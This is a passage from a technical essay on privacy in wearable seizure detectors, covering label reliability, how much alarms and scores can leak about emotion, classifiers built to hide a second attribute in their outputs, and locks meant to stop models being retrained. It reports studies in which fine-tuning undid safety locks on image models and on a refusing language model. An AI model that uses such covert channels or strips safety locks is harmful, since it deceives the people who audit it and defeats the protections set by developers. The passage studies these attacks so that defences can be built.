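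Readers also disagree with their own earlier readings. In *Expert Agreement on Identification and Characterization of Electrographic Seizures* (Castellano, Jain and colleagues, 2023), 19 epileptologists read clips containing events that earlier readers had marked as seizures. Only about a third of them recognised a typical event. Three of the 19 had seen the original recordings before, and they agreed with their own earlier readings with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.67. *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts* (Yuan, Katyal and colleagues, 2025) found better self-agreement, 87% to 96%, when 13 experts read 100 EEGs twice, but those experts were judging broader kinds of abnormality, not seizures.

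*Unveiling variability*, a systematic review of studies up to June 2023, found more agreement, with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.88 for seizure detection when experienced readers see the raw EEG. Differences between the patient populations probably explain some of the gap, since Jing and colleagues studied patterns that are common in critically ill patients and hard to classify.

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five to seven experts read each of 604 recordings for status epilepticus, a state of prolonged or very frequent seizures. Some of the researchers work for the device maker Ceribell. The number of cases ranged from 4 to 18 depending on which three readers formed the majority. Yet in 96.4% of recordings, at least 80% of the readers agreed on whether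 the patient had the condition, so the disagreement was concentrated in a small share of recordings.

None of these studies can establish that the assumption holds for every window, but it probably does. A tired reader can miss an obvious seizure, so "no seizure" is a possible label for any window, and the proof needs only one label that is possible for every window. The assumption probably also holds if the label means what happened in the brain instead of what a reader wrote down, because a small seizure deep in the brain can leave the scalp EEG looking normal, and toothbrushing can produce a rhythm that looks like a seizure.

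The theorem's weakness is that it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of a different label the same as an even chance. When labels are nearly certain, the service may have almost no chance of guessing the attribute that leaks.

### Making the detector's own decision the task

Stadler and colleagues prove that if the label is a fixed function of the window, an encoder can satisfy the principle perfectly (γ = 0) by releasing only that label. Once the detector's weights and threshold are frozen, its decision is a fixed function of the window, although the neurologist's verdict is not. So if the task is to report the detector's decision, a device that runs the whole network and releases only that decision reveals nothing beyond the task.

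The result depends on which answer the task requires. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) develops a theory in which a representation must keep at least whatever determines the best action, so the minimum depends on how errors are scored. A yes or no is enough for a carer who only needs to know whether to come, but a neurologist who wants a well-calibrated probability of seizure needs the representation to preserve that probability, which can reveal more.

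Redefining the task is legitimate, but the protection then depends on which decision is chosen. A device that flagged "seizure or fear" would satisfy the principle perfectly if someone declared that to be its task. Even a properly chosen label can reveal private information through correlation. In the face data, "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so the attractiveness label alone helped an observer guess gender. Someone still has to check what a seizure decision reveals about emotion, particularly when a recipient collects many such decisions.

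### The cost of hiding emotion alone

A manufacturer that promises to hide only emotion faces a different limit. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, studied a single attribute fixed in advance. Suppose the wearer is either calm or afraid, and let err₀ and err₁ be the detector's error rates in those two states. Then

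err₀ + err₁ ≥ ½ (d − √a)²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much the frequency of seizures differs between the two states. The adversary's advantage, a, is how much more often the best possible adversary answers "afraid" when the wearer is afraid than when the wearer is calm. The bound applies when a is no greater than d².

Suppose seizures occur in 0.1% of calm windows and 2% of fearful ones. If a representation hides fear completely, the detector must flag the same share of windows in both states. If it flags 0.1%, it catches at most one in twenty of the seizures that come with fear. If it flags 2%, it falsely flags at least 1.9% of calm windows, or about 400 in a day of calm four-second windows. Whatever share it flags, its error rates in calm and fearful windows must add up to at least 1.9 percentage points. The formula gives a weaker minimum of about 0.4 points.

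This drawback is a reason to prefer the more modest rule of hiding only what the system reveals about emotion beyond what the seizure label reveals. Under that rule, the detector may flag more windows when the wearer is afraid, as long as the representation doesn't separate fearful from calm windows with the same label. Zhao and colleagues don't allow for this, which is one of Stadler and colleagues' objections.

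If seizures are equally common in both states, d is zero and hiding emotion no longer has to make detection worse. It still can, because seizure detection and emotion recognition share features such as band power.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much can survive when an attribute is hidden completely. The most an erased representation Z can keep about the original representation X is

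I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about X once the attribute A is known. In favourable cases, a method can therefore remove the attribute and keep everything else. It does so by pairing each representation from one group with an equally common one from the other group and giving both the same code. An observer who sees the code can't tell which group it came from. On text representations from an OpenAI model, the method hid religion better than its rivals while keeping a similar amount of other information.

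The favourable case differs greatly from EEG. The proof assumes that no representation occurs in more than one group, which means that anyone could have read the attribute perfectly before the pairing. This is not true of emotion. The pairing also doesn't take the task into account, so it could match a calm window without a seizure to a fearful window with one, which would hide the fear but ruin the detector. Engineers could restrict the pairing to windows with the same seizure label, but they would need to know how common each representation is in each emotional state, both during and between seizures.

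## What the alarm itself can reveal

If the whole network runs on the device, a relative, an employer or the manufacturer can learn about the wearer's emotions only from what the device sends. How much they can learn depends on the form of that output.

### Counting the bits

Entropy measures how much an output could reveal. If an output takes the value i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

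H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to zero, because the result is rarely a surprise. An output's entropy limits how much a recipient can learn from it, on average, about the wearer's emotions, even if the recipient can compare it with the wearer's calendar.

The table assumes that a detector evaluates the signal every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. It shows the most information that each of four kinds of output could carry.

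| Output | What leaves the device | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 128 numbers of 32 bits each, every two seconds | 177 million bits |
| Continuous score | One 8-bit number every two seconds | 345,600 bits |
| Yes-or-no alarm | The two-second step in which each alarm starts, with two alarms a day on average | About 32 bits |
| Daily count | The number of alarms, two on average | About 2.8 bits |

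The first two figures are simple multiplication. Real scores carry less, because neighbouring windows resemble each other. A yes or no every two seconds could carry 43,200 bits a day if both answers were equally likely, but alarms are rare. With p = 2/43,200, the entropy is highest when alarms occur independently of each other, and it is then

43,200 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] ≈ 31.7 bits

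The figure for the daily count assumes the least predictable distribution with an average of two.

An employer might want to log which of nine emotions the wearer felt each hour. If all nine are equally likely and each hour is independent of the others, a day's log contains 24 × log₂ 9, or about 76 bits. A day of alarms can't hold one such log without losing information, while a day of scores could hold more than 4,500.

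A lossy log could still be fairly good. Rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, implies that a log squeezed into 32 bits can be right for at most 68% of the hours on average. A device that came close to this limit would have to use all its alarms for the code and leave none for seizures. Real moods are also less varied than the example assumes. If the wearer is in a neutral mood 90% of the time and the other eight states share the rest equally, the log shrinks to about 18 bits and could fit.

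The alarms could easily convey one coarse fact a day, such as whether the wearer was mostly anxious. That fact takes at most one bit, so even the daily count could convey it. A device designed to leak it could start its alarms on even-numbered steps on anxious days and odd-numbered steps on calm ones, and nobody would notice a two-second delay.

The 32-bit limit also depends on details that a manufacturer could easily overlook. If the phone records alarms to the millisecond instead of the nearest two seconds, each alarm could carry another 11 bits. Battery reports and repeated transmissions could also carry information. The device would have to round alarm times and send everything else on a fixed schedule.

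How much the alarms can reveal depends mostly on how many there are. *Responsive Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Drug Resistant Epilepsy* (2021), by Fisher, DesMarteau and colleagues, one of whom works for the manufacturer LivaNova, describes an implanted nerve stimulator. The device responds when the average heart rate over the last ten seconds exceeds the average of the previous five minutes by a set percentage. At the most sensitive setting, 20%, it catches about 80% of seizures but also responds to something else about seven times an hour. The times of that many events could carry about 1,600 bits of information a day. The hourly totals alone could carry about 100 bits, which is more than the emotion log requires.

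### A score that carries a second message

An output's entropy limits how much it could reveal, but the output of an honestly built classifier usually reveals much less than that about unrelated attributes. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained ordinary networks to recognise one attribute in photographs of faces, then tried to infer another from the output alone. A smile detector's output was almost no help in guessing gender. It let them guess correctly about 79% of the time whether the person's mouth was open, but the correct answer to "is this person smiling?" would have been nearly as useful, because smiles and open mouths tend to go together.

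Song and Shmatikov found unrelated attributes much easier to read from hidden layers, which is a good reason to keep the representation on the device. But Malekzadeh and colleagues assumed that each person used the classifier once, whereas a seizure detector would release 43,200 scores a day about the same wearer. A tendency too slight to matter in one score could become clear over a day.

Their main finding is that a dishonest supplier can build a classifier that does its advertised job and also hides a second attribute in its score. They illustrate this with two unrelated yes-or-no attributes and a score that takes only four values. In a seizure detector, the values might mean the following.

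| Score | Seizure? | Afraid? | Alarm with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 0.2 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A clinic sees a score of 0.2 as a slightly less confident "no seizure", but the supplier, who knows the code, reads it as fear. If the device compares the score with 0.5 and sends only the result, 0 and 0.2 both become "no alarm", and 0.8 and 1 both become "alarm". This removes the difference between calm and fear, and by the data processing inequality, no later analysis of the alarms can restore it.

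This works only if the device makes the comparison before sending anything and the supplier can't change the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the same detector would also sound an alarm whenever the wearer was afraid. A supplier could also encode the message by adding or suppressing alarms. That would make the detector less accurate, but a few extra false alarms might go unnoticed in a product that already produces many.

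The attack worked well on real photographs. In the more successful versions, a smile detector's score revealed the person's gender more than nine times in ten, while its accuracy on smiles stayed within about a percentage point of the ordinary detector's. Attributes that are hard to recognise, such as wavy hair, were also harder to hide in the score. Emotion would probably be hard to hide in a wearable with few electrodes, since a detector can't pass on an emotion that it fails to recognise.

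Malekzadeh and colleagues found no easy defence. Deleting up to half of the network's weights often left much of the hidden ability in place, and adding noise to the scores makes them less useful. A smaller network trained to imitate the dishonest one's scores also learned the hidden code, sometimes almost perfectly. This weakens the case for distillation as a form of purpose limitation, because a small network that learns only from seizure scores is protected only if those scores contain no hidden code. Since dishonest classifiers are also hard to tell from ordinary ones, withholding the score is safer than relying on inspecting the network.

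### When alarms follow stress

An alarm that reports only whether it has detected a seizure can still reveal something about emotion if seizures are more common at stressful times. Patients often believe they are. *Anti-Inflammatory and Antioxidant Strategies in Epilepsy*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Ferlisi and Shorvon in which 82% of patients at an epilepsy clinic named stress as a trigger, making it the most commonly named one. But specific emotions seem to provoke seizures only rarely, according to *Stress and Epilepsy* (2023).

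The evidence that stress causes seizures is weaker than these reports suggest. *Impact of Stress on Epilepsy* (2021) describes small studies that found more seizures after wars, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. But stressed people may also sleep badly, drink more or miss their medication, which makes the effect of stress itself hard to isolate. *Investigation of stress hormones across multiday seizure cycles* (2026) found no significant relationship between perceived stress and the multiday cycles over which some people's seizure risk rises and falls.

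Cui, Balzekas and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived seizure risk in epilepsy*, followed 69 people who completed 12,590 short surveys about their mood, stress and seizures. Each step up on a three-point stress scale was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of reporting a seizure in the next 24 hours. The association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for earlier seizures and the patients' own sense of risk. They suggest that stress and low mood may result from recent seizures rather than predict new ones. In the four people with EEG implants, stress and mood did not predict seizures confirmed by EEG, but with so few people, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

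A seizure alarm can help someone guess whether the wearer is stressed, even if they don't know whether stress causes seizures. Cui and colleagues found an even stronger link between stress and seizures reported in the previous 24 hours, where each step up in stress multiplied the odds of such a seizure by 3.25. Suppose a wearer is unusually stressed on 20% of days without a recent seizure. If the same ratio applied, they would be unusually stressed on about 45% of days with one. An employer who learned of the seizure could therefore make a better guess about the wearer's stress, even if the seizure caused it.

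An alarm is weaker evidence than a seizure, because many alarms are false. If only one alarm in seven were real and the false ones were unrelated to stress, an alarm would raise the employer's estimate only from 20% to about 24%. But false alarms can depend on what the wearer is doing and perhaps feeling.

### False alarms during excitement

Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, tested wristbands that measure movement and skin conductance on 152 hospital patients. The detection software, from the manufacturer Empatica, caught 65 of 66 convulsive seizures but raised 357 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven was real. None of the false alarms occurred during rest. Children had 1.26 false alarms a day and adults 0.57, a difference the researchers attribute to children being more likely to dance, play video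 games or shake dice excitedly.

An alarm during a restful night is strong evidence of a seizure, while one in the afternoon more often reflects vigorous movement. Nearly half of the children had no false alarms, but a few had very many. For one of those few, a log of alarm times might roughly show when the child was playing excitedly. Onorati and colleagues did not measure emotion, so this is a plausible reading of their results rather than something they tested.

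Detectors that rely on heart signals have a similar problem, but their designers can make emotional arousal less likely to trigger them. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) set each patient's threshold 5% above the highest value in the first day's recording, excluding seizures. That day, they invited patients to ride an exercise bike and take a stressful arithmetic test, and they also invited adults to watch a horror film. Ordinary fear and strain could then raise the threshold instead of causing alarms later.

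In the 17 patients suited to this method, the detector caught 38 of 42 seizures and raised 90 false alarms, or 2.5 a day on average. The researchers checked the video for causes:

- Movement or a change of position accounted for 20 false alarms.
- Another 17 came as patients were waking up or falling asleep.
- Patients were in the bathroom or on their way there for 16.
- The aftermath of a seizure accounted for 12.

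The other 25 had no clear cause on video. Some may have come from emotions that the camera couldn't show, but the study doesn't establish that. The known causes are private too, since few people would want an employer to know when they wake up or go to the bathroom.

Reducing false alarms protects privacy and also spares people lost sleep and frustration. A less sensitive setting on the Empatica wristband cut false alarms from 357 to 113 but missed two more seizures. Jeppesen and colleagues instead used a smartphone to prompt the wearer to respond and complete a short test. When patients or carers used it as instructed, the test cancelled all 47 false alarms and confirmed all 15 seizures. If the phone contacted a carer only when the wearer failed the test, a false alarm that the wearer cancelled would stay on the phone. The study did not use the test at night, with children under ten or with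 people who have intellectual disabilities, so those cases would need another safeguard.

Sending fewer details limits what the remaining false alarms can reveal. A daily count leaves out their times, so an employer can't match them to meetings. But a carer needs to know immediately when a seizure starts, so a count can replace the alarm only for recipients who don't have to respond. The device could send immediate alarms to the carer, a daily count to the clinic and nothing to the manufacturer.

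### What clinicians lose

Clinicians have good reasons to want more than a count of alarms. At the Empatica wristband's false-alarm rate, a week with seven alarms might contain one seizure, and a neurologist who treated every alarm as a seizure might increase the patient's medication unnecessarily. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* (2026) gives the same figure of about 15% real alerts and lists brushing teeth, cycling and preparing food among the causes of false ones. A score could help a neurologist decide which alarms to doubt, but the recording shows much more.

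Studies of home EEG show how much clinicians rely on recordings. The 2025 protocol for *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* describes a trial of electrodes under the scalp. The trial's software caught 89% of seizures in earlier data but raised 5.5 false alarms a day. Technicians remove suspected errors before the doctor sees the results, and the doctor can open the full recording at any time. In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* (2025), a 15-month study, specialists compared the signal with each patient's known seizure patterns and watched for rhythms caused by movements such as walking.

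Doctors also need recordings to find seizures that the detector missed. In *Improving epilepsy monitoring using long-term, in-home-bi-modal seizure monitoring device* (2025), two neurologists reviewed every recording from 14 patients. They used the seizures that patients and carers had reported to find similar unreported events, and also looked for seizures without visible movement. They could not have done this if the device had sent only alarms.

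The US medical device regulator, the FDA, cleared Empatica's Embrace wristband for uses that included storing movement, skin conductance and temperature data for a health professional to review. The newer EpiMonitor system also transmits such data for review in cloud software, according to the FDA text reproduced by Innolitics. A cloud copy is convenient for the clinic, but it also gives whoever controls the server signals that could be used to recognise emotions.

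A compromise would be to send a short recording around each alarm. The wristband takes 32 movement readings a second on each of three axes and four skin conductance readings a second, so a two-minute clip contains 12,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, two clips a day come to 384,000 bits, slightly more than a full day of scores. If the device worked as declared, the clips would reveal only four minutes of the day, far less than continuous recording would. But a device that secretly logged emotions could hide the whole 76-bit emotion log in tiny changes to the numbers, and the clips would not help a doctor find missed seizures.

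For decisions that need full recordings, the device could keep them in encrypted storage, and the wearer could release a chosen period to the clinic, perhaps the fortnight after a change of medication. The clinic would still receive data that could reveal emotion, but for two weeks instead of years. Some decisions need no recordings. Fisher and colleagues describe clinicians using daily and hourly counts to adjust the nerve stimulator's threshold.

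### What manufacturers lose

Manufacturers want recordings for a different reason, to train detectors to distinguish seizures from everyday activities. Empatica trained its software on hospital data and on recordings of people brushing their teeth, clapping, gesturing and driving on bumpy roads. Recordings of ordinary life would also help train an emotion recogniser, so the data that helps reduce false alarms is particularly sensitive.

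Withholding it could therefore protect the wearer from the manufacturer but leave other recipients with more false alarms to interpret. The device could instead adapt to its wearer without sending anything. In earlier tests on stored recordings, Jeppesen and colleagues used an algorithm that kept adjusting to each patient. It raised 0.22 false alarms a day but caught only 71% of seizures. Manufacturers could also pay volunteers to record everyday activities under separate consent, but volunteers without epilepsy can't supply seizures, and a few hours of staged activities such as toothbrushing won't cover everything patients do in a year.

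## Locking a model's weights against a second task

Limiting what a detector sends doesn't help against someone who has a copy of its network, because they can fine-tune it on emotion recordings.

Capability locking is meant to stop people from retraining a seizure detector to recognise emotions. Before releasing the network, its developers change the weights so that it still detects seizures but is hard to retrain for this second task, or so that only someone with a key can retrain it. Researchers have developed such locks mainly for image and language models, to stop people from adapting published models to infer private traits from photographs, copy an artist's style or answer dangerous requests. Nearly every lock relies on a guess about how someone will try to retrain the model, and locks have often failed when the guess was wrong.

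### Spoiling the task before any retraining

Non-transferable learning, which dates from 2022, makes a network bad at a second task as it stands. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) give the basic objective in their survey, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*. Training minimises

loss on the permitted data − λ × loss on the restricted data

Because of the minus sign, training makes the network worse on the restricted data, and λ sets how much weight this gets. Some versions also increase the distance between the network's representations of the two kinds of data.

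Most of these methods stop a network from doing the same job on another kind of input, such as reading digits in street photographs as well as in scanned handwriting. The seizure detector's problem is slightly different, because emotion recognition is a separate task with its own labels. Of the 11 methods that Hong and colleagues list, only two allow the restricted task to have its own labels.

The larger problem is that retraining undoes the lock's effect. In a test on images, Deng, Pang and colleagues (*SOPHON*, 2024) retrained a whole network that had this kind of lock. It reached 84–87% on the restricted task, compared with 85% for an unlocked network.

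Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Probe-Me-Not*. They plotted the representations of a network with a non-transferable lock. The restricted images had moved away from the permitted ones, but images of the same class still lay close together. A new head can easily separate these clusters. A seizure detector with this lock might represent all emotion recordings far from the permitted ones while still keeping fearful windows apart from calm ones.

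### Training against a simulated opponent

For a lock to survive retraining, developers have to design it with retraining in mind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, trace this idea to task blocking, which Henderson and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper on "self-destructing models". Task blocking reverses meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. Developers simulate the unwanted retraining while they are still building the model, and look for weights from which that retraining works poorly.

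SOPHON applies the same idea to image classifiers and image generators. For a seizure detector, its objective would be to minimise

−average of L_emotion(φ(f)) + μ × average of L_seizure(f)

Here f is the network, φ(f) is the network after fine-tuning, and L is the loss on each task. The first average covers the emotion recordings and the ways of fine-tuning. μ sets the weight given to seizure detection.

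No formula gives the loss after fine-tuning, so Deng and colleagues run the fine-tuning and measure it. Their method alternates between two loops.

The suppression loop copies the current network and fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on restricted data, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size. After each step, it measures the copy's error on other restricted data. It then changes the original network's weights in the direction that should increase the total of those errors. Calculating that direction exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so the loop uses an approximation.

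The reinforcement loop trains the original network on its own task to repair damage from the suppression loop. By default, the two loops alternate for 800 rounds.

### Why cross-entropy fails in the suppression loop

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct label's raw score is p − 1. In normal training p approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks and training stabilises.

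The suppression loop pushes p towards 0 instead. The gradient is largest there and the loss has no upper limit, so nothing makes the updates settle. When Deng and colleagues tried this, the loss fluctuated or became NaN (not a number).

They replaced it with what they call inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − p), which the suppression loop minimises. Its gradient is p, which approaches zero as the network gets worse. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the ordinary gradient grows from 0.1 to 0.99 in size, while the inverse one shrinks from 0.9 to 0.01. They saw no instability in more than 200 runs with this loss or a second replacement.

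The second replacement trains the network to give every label the same probability. It needs no labelled data, but it suppresses every classification of the restricted inputs, not only the unwanted one. Deng and colleagues give the example of a model that may recognise gender but not race from face photographs, for which only inverse cross-entropy would work. The same applies to a seizure detector because seizure detection and emotion recognition would use the same EEG, so the label-free version could damage seizure detection as well. Deng and colleagues' classification experiments didn't test this situation, because the permitted and restricted images always came from different datasets.

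### SOPHON's results in 2024

In the main test, the network's own task was to tell apart ten easily classified kinds of object. The restricted task was to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The table shows accuracy on the restricted task after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Random guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Accuracy on its own task | Restricted task, only last layer retrained | Restricted task, whole network retrained |
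|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 99.6% | 44.5% | about 85% |
| Non-transferable | 90.2% | 56.2% | 84–87% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.4% | 13–15% |
| Trained from scratch | | | 62.7% |

This was a striking result at the time, because the locked network was far harder to train than one with random weights. But locking also raised the network's error rate on its own task from 0.4% to 3.8%, which would be far too high for a seizure detector. If every error were a window wrongly flagged as a seizure, a day of four-second windows would contain about 820 false flags instead of 86.

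How well the lock worked also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. With three of the five optimisers that Deng and colleagues tried, accuracy was still rising at the end of the test, so they trained for another 30 epochs. Two of the three then reached 75.6% and 78.8%, 10 to 13 percentage points above training from scratch. The third averaged 49.8% but varied greatly between runs.

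The optimiser that reached 75.6% was the one Deng and colleagues had used in their own simulation, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't explain that failure. A likelier explanation is the length of the simulation. The suppression loop simulated only 50 steps of fine-tuning, whereas 50 epochs contain about 12,500 steps. Deng and colleagues point out that getting past the lock took about ten times as much training as starting afresh, but it also produced a better model.

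Hong and colleagues later tested SOPHON and four non-transferable methods on another pair of image datasets, using a smaller network. The five locked networks initially scored between 10% and 25% on the restricted images, while an unlocked network scored 65.7% without any retraining. Hong and colleagues then tried 15 ways of removing the locks, and for each lock at least one raised accuracy to between 53% and 73%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data raised SOPHON's accuracy from 24.8% to 72.9%.

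In this test SOPHON also cut accuracy on the network's own task from 88.2% to 69.5%. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs an extremely large number of training epochs, and they gave every method at most 50, so it might have performed better with more training. Such long training would be a practical objection, though a manufacturer that trains one detector for thousands of wearers could afford it.

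### EncoderLock and probes on a frozen encoder

Ding and colleagues address an easier problem with EncoderLock, a method they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They assume that the attacker can send inputs to an encoder and train a head on the representations it returns, but cannot see the weights. The attacker could be an outsider with hosted access, or a cloud service that runs the detector's head.

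The method changes very few weights, on average less than 0.1% of them in the main tests. It picks those that matter a lot for the restricted task and little for the permitted one, judging by the ratio of the two gradients. It then adjusts them to minimise

L_permitted + log(1 + α × L_permitted / L_restricted)

The logarithm keeps the second term from overwhelming the first. After each round, Ding and colleagues discard the head they were training against and train a new one from random weights. This partly corrects the weakness of adversarial censoring, in which the encoder may learn to hide information from only one particular discriminator. They tested one locked encoder with 16 different heads, and none scored above 17.9% on the restricted digits, which the original encoder had recognised about 95% of the time.

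In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to stop an encoder trained on everyday objects from being used to classify military vehicles. How well this worked depended on the training data they had.

| What the developer had | Military vehicles | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| Labelled pictures | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| Pictures without labels | 18.3% | 93.4% |
| Only a description, used to generate pictures | 23.7% | 92.9% |

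The last row is relevant to emotion recognition because a manufacturer may want to exclude states, such as boredom, that the public datasets don't cover. Image generators can produce a convincing image of a tank from a sentence, but producing convincing EEG of boredom would be much harder.

EncoderLock worked less well when the two tasks were similar. With a network trained on synthetic digits, it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers only from 90.4% to 41.4%. When Ding and colleagues swapped the two datasets and used the version without labels, accuracy on the restricted digits fell only from 97.0% to 94.0%. The military lock also reduced accuracy more on a dataset of weapons than on ordinary vehicles or animals, apparently because it had made the encoder ignore gun barrels. Seizure detection and emotion recognition draw on many of the same electrodes and frequencies, so an EEG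 version would probably have the same difficulty, and it could also reduce accuracy on other tasks that use the shared features.

Ding and colleagues did not test what happens when someone retrains the encoder itself. EncoderLock is therefore evidence that nobody can read emotion from the features, but it provides little evidence about what someone who holds the weights could do.

### Locks with a key

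Some locks are meant to keep a model useful only to authorised people. Hong and colleagues describe one kind in which the key is a secret pattern in the input. Developers train the network to work normally when the input contains the pattern and to perform no better than chance when it doesn't. A seizure detector could add the pattern to every window before processing it, so a stolen copy of the network would be useless without the pattern.

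The wristband needs the key pattern to work, so it would have to store the key alongside the network. Someone who can copy the network can probably copy the key too, unless special hardware keeps them secret.

A second kind restricts retraining. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, choose 70% of a network's weights early in training, train only those, and leave the rest at their random starting values. They publish all the weights but keep secret which ones they trained. Authorised users get the list and fine-tune only those weights. Anyone without the list changes the trained and untrained weights together, which in theory disturbs what the network has learned.

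In practice, this weakened fine-tuning but didn't block it. A locked language model with 1.1 billion weights averaged 59.6% over nine test scores after its whole network was fine-tuned without the key, compared with 68.6% for an unlocked one. Even for authorised users, the list doesn't fully restore performance.

This kind of key is also not specific to one task. The lock would hinder a researcher adapting a seizure encoder to detect strokes, and a hospital would need the key to adjust the encoder to a new patient. The hospital could then use the key to retrain the detector for emotion as easily as for seizures.

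### Immunisation and the 2026 evaluations

In newer work on published models, researchers usually call this kind of lock immunisation. In November 2026 Li and colleagues tested whether four such methods, IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CONDNUM, still worked when the person retraining the model did something the developer hadn't simulated.

Their main tests used image generators immunised against imitating particular artists. They fine-tuned an immunised model and an ordinary one on each artist's work, then measured how similar the resulting pictures were to the artist's own. The protection score is the percentage by which immunisation reduced that similarity. A score of 0 means immunisation made no difference, and a negative score means the immunised model learned the style better. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so a score of only 20 can reflect a visible difference.

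The table gives averages over five artists for IMMA and CLAMP, and over four groups of artists for MIMA.

| Method | Retraining as the developer simulated it | Different data | Different training setting | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 | not tested |

In the data test for MIMA, only the text accompanying the pictures differed. Changing a single training setting made the immunised model slightly easier to adapt than the ordinary one in all four groups.

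The last column is perhaps the most worrying. The same network can often have different weights that compute exactly the same outputs. Protection shrank when Li and colleagues started from such an equivalent version, so part of it depended on the particular weights the developer had published rather than on what the model could do.

Results for image classifiers were more mixed. CONDNUM makes it slow to train a linear head on a frozen encoder, which is close to the way researchers probe EEG networks. When Li and colleagues altered the training images slightly, CONDNUM's protection score fell below zero on two of four datasets but was still 26.6 on another. CLAMP's score fell below zero on one of the four. Some protection can therefore survive, but a developer can't tell in advance on which datasets.

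Immunising a model with more varied text descriptions didn't help much. Li and colleagues used five descriptions instead of one, then retrained the model with descriptions of another kind. The average score was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the version immunised with only one. Using the opponent's own training setting during immunisation didn't restore the protection either.

A seizure detector's manufacturer would be in a similar position. It might immunise the network using the FACED dataset, while an employer might retrain it on recordings of office workers and their calendars. If a lock on image generators weakens when the pictures change, there is little reason to expect a lock on an EEG model to hold when the people, equipment and source of emotion all change.

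### Slowing retraining down

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published the same month, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that their method, BECON, "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

Several recent methods, CONDNUM among them, try to slow retraining by changing the shape of the loss. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. If the surface curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, progress can be slow. The condition number κ is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. For a simple bowl-shaped surface and a suitable step size, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most

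(1 − 1/κ)^t × the squared distance at the start

With κ = 10, this bound falls to a hundredth of its starting value after about 44 steps, and with κ = 1,000 it takes about 4,600. But it is only an upper bound, so retraining can be faster. Nguyen and colleagues show that progress also depends on how steep the loss surface is near the released weights. BECON is therefore designed to put the model on a plateau, where the gradient for the unwanted task is small and the first steps make little progress.

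To test this, they took a language model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tuned it on harmful examples only. The table shows what percentage of its answers to malicious prompts were then judged harmful by a moderation model. TAR and RepNoise are older locking methods.

| Method | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
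| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON looks almost perfect after five epochs, but after 100 all three are about equally bad, so reporting only the five-epoch results would be very misleading. Achieving the delay also lowered the model's accuracy on one set of general science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%.

This problem may be unavoidable for methods that work by slowing fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents a proof that an attacker who adapts to the lock can efficiently undo any such method.

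### The most a lock can achieve

Even a lock that no amount of retraining could get past would not stop someone from deleting the weights and training an emotion recogniser from scratch. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe training from scratch as the adversary's worst case, and Ding and colleagues suggest using the accuracy of a network trained this way as the threshold for calling an encoder secure.

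For a given amount of data and computing time, a lock therefore takes away

max(unlocked, scratch) − max(locked, scratch)

where each term is the accuracy someone would reach by that route. In SOPHON's main test this was about 85 − 62.7, or 22 points. The locked network's 10 to 15% doesn't appear in the answer, because nobody would settle for it. After 50 epochs with the most successful optimiser, the locked network reached 78.8%. If the unlocked one stayed near 85%, the lock was then worth only about six points.

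Lowering accuracy on the restricted task all the way to chance is therefore wasteful. A lock that stopped at 62.7% would have protected people just as well and might have done less harm to the network's performance on its intended task. Likewise, making the locked network slower to retrain helps only until retraining it takes more effort than training a new one from scratch.

### What a lock would be worth on EEG

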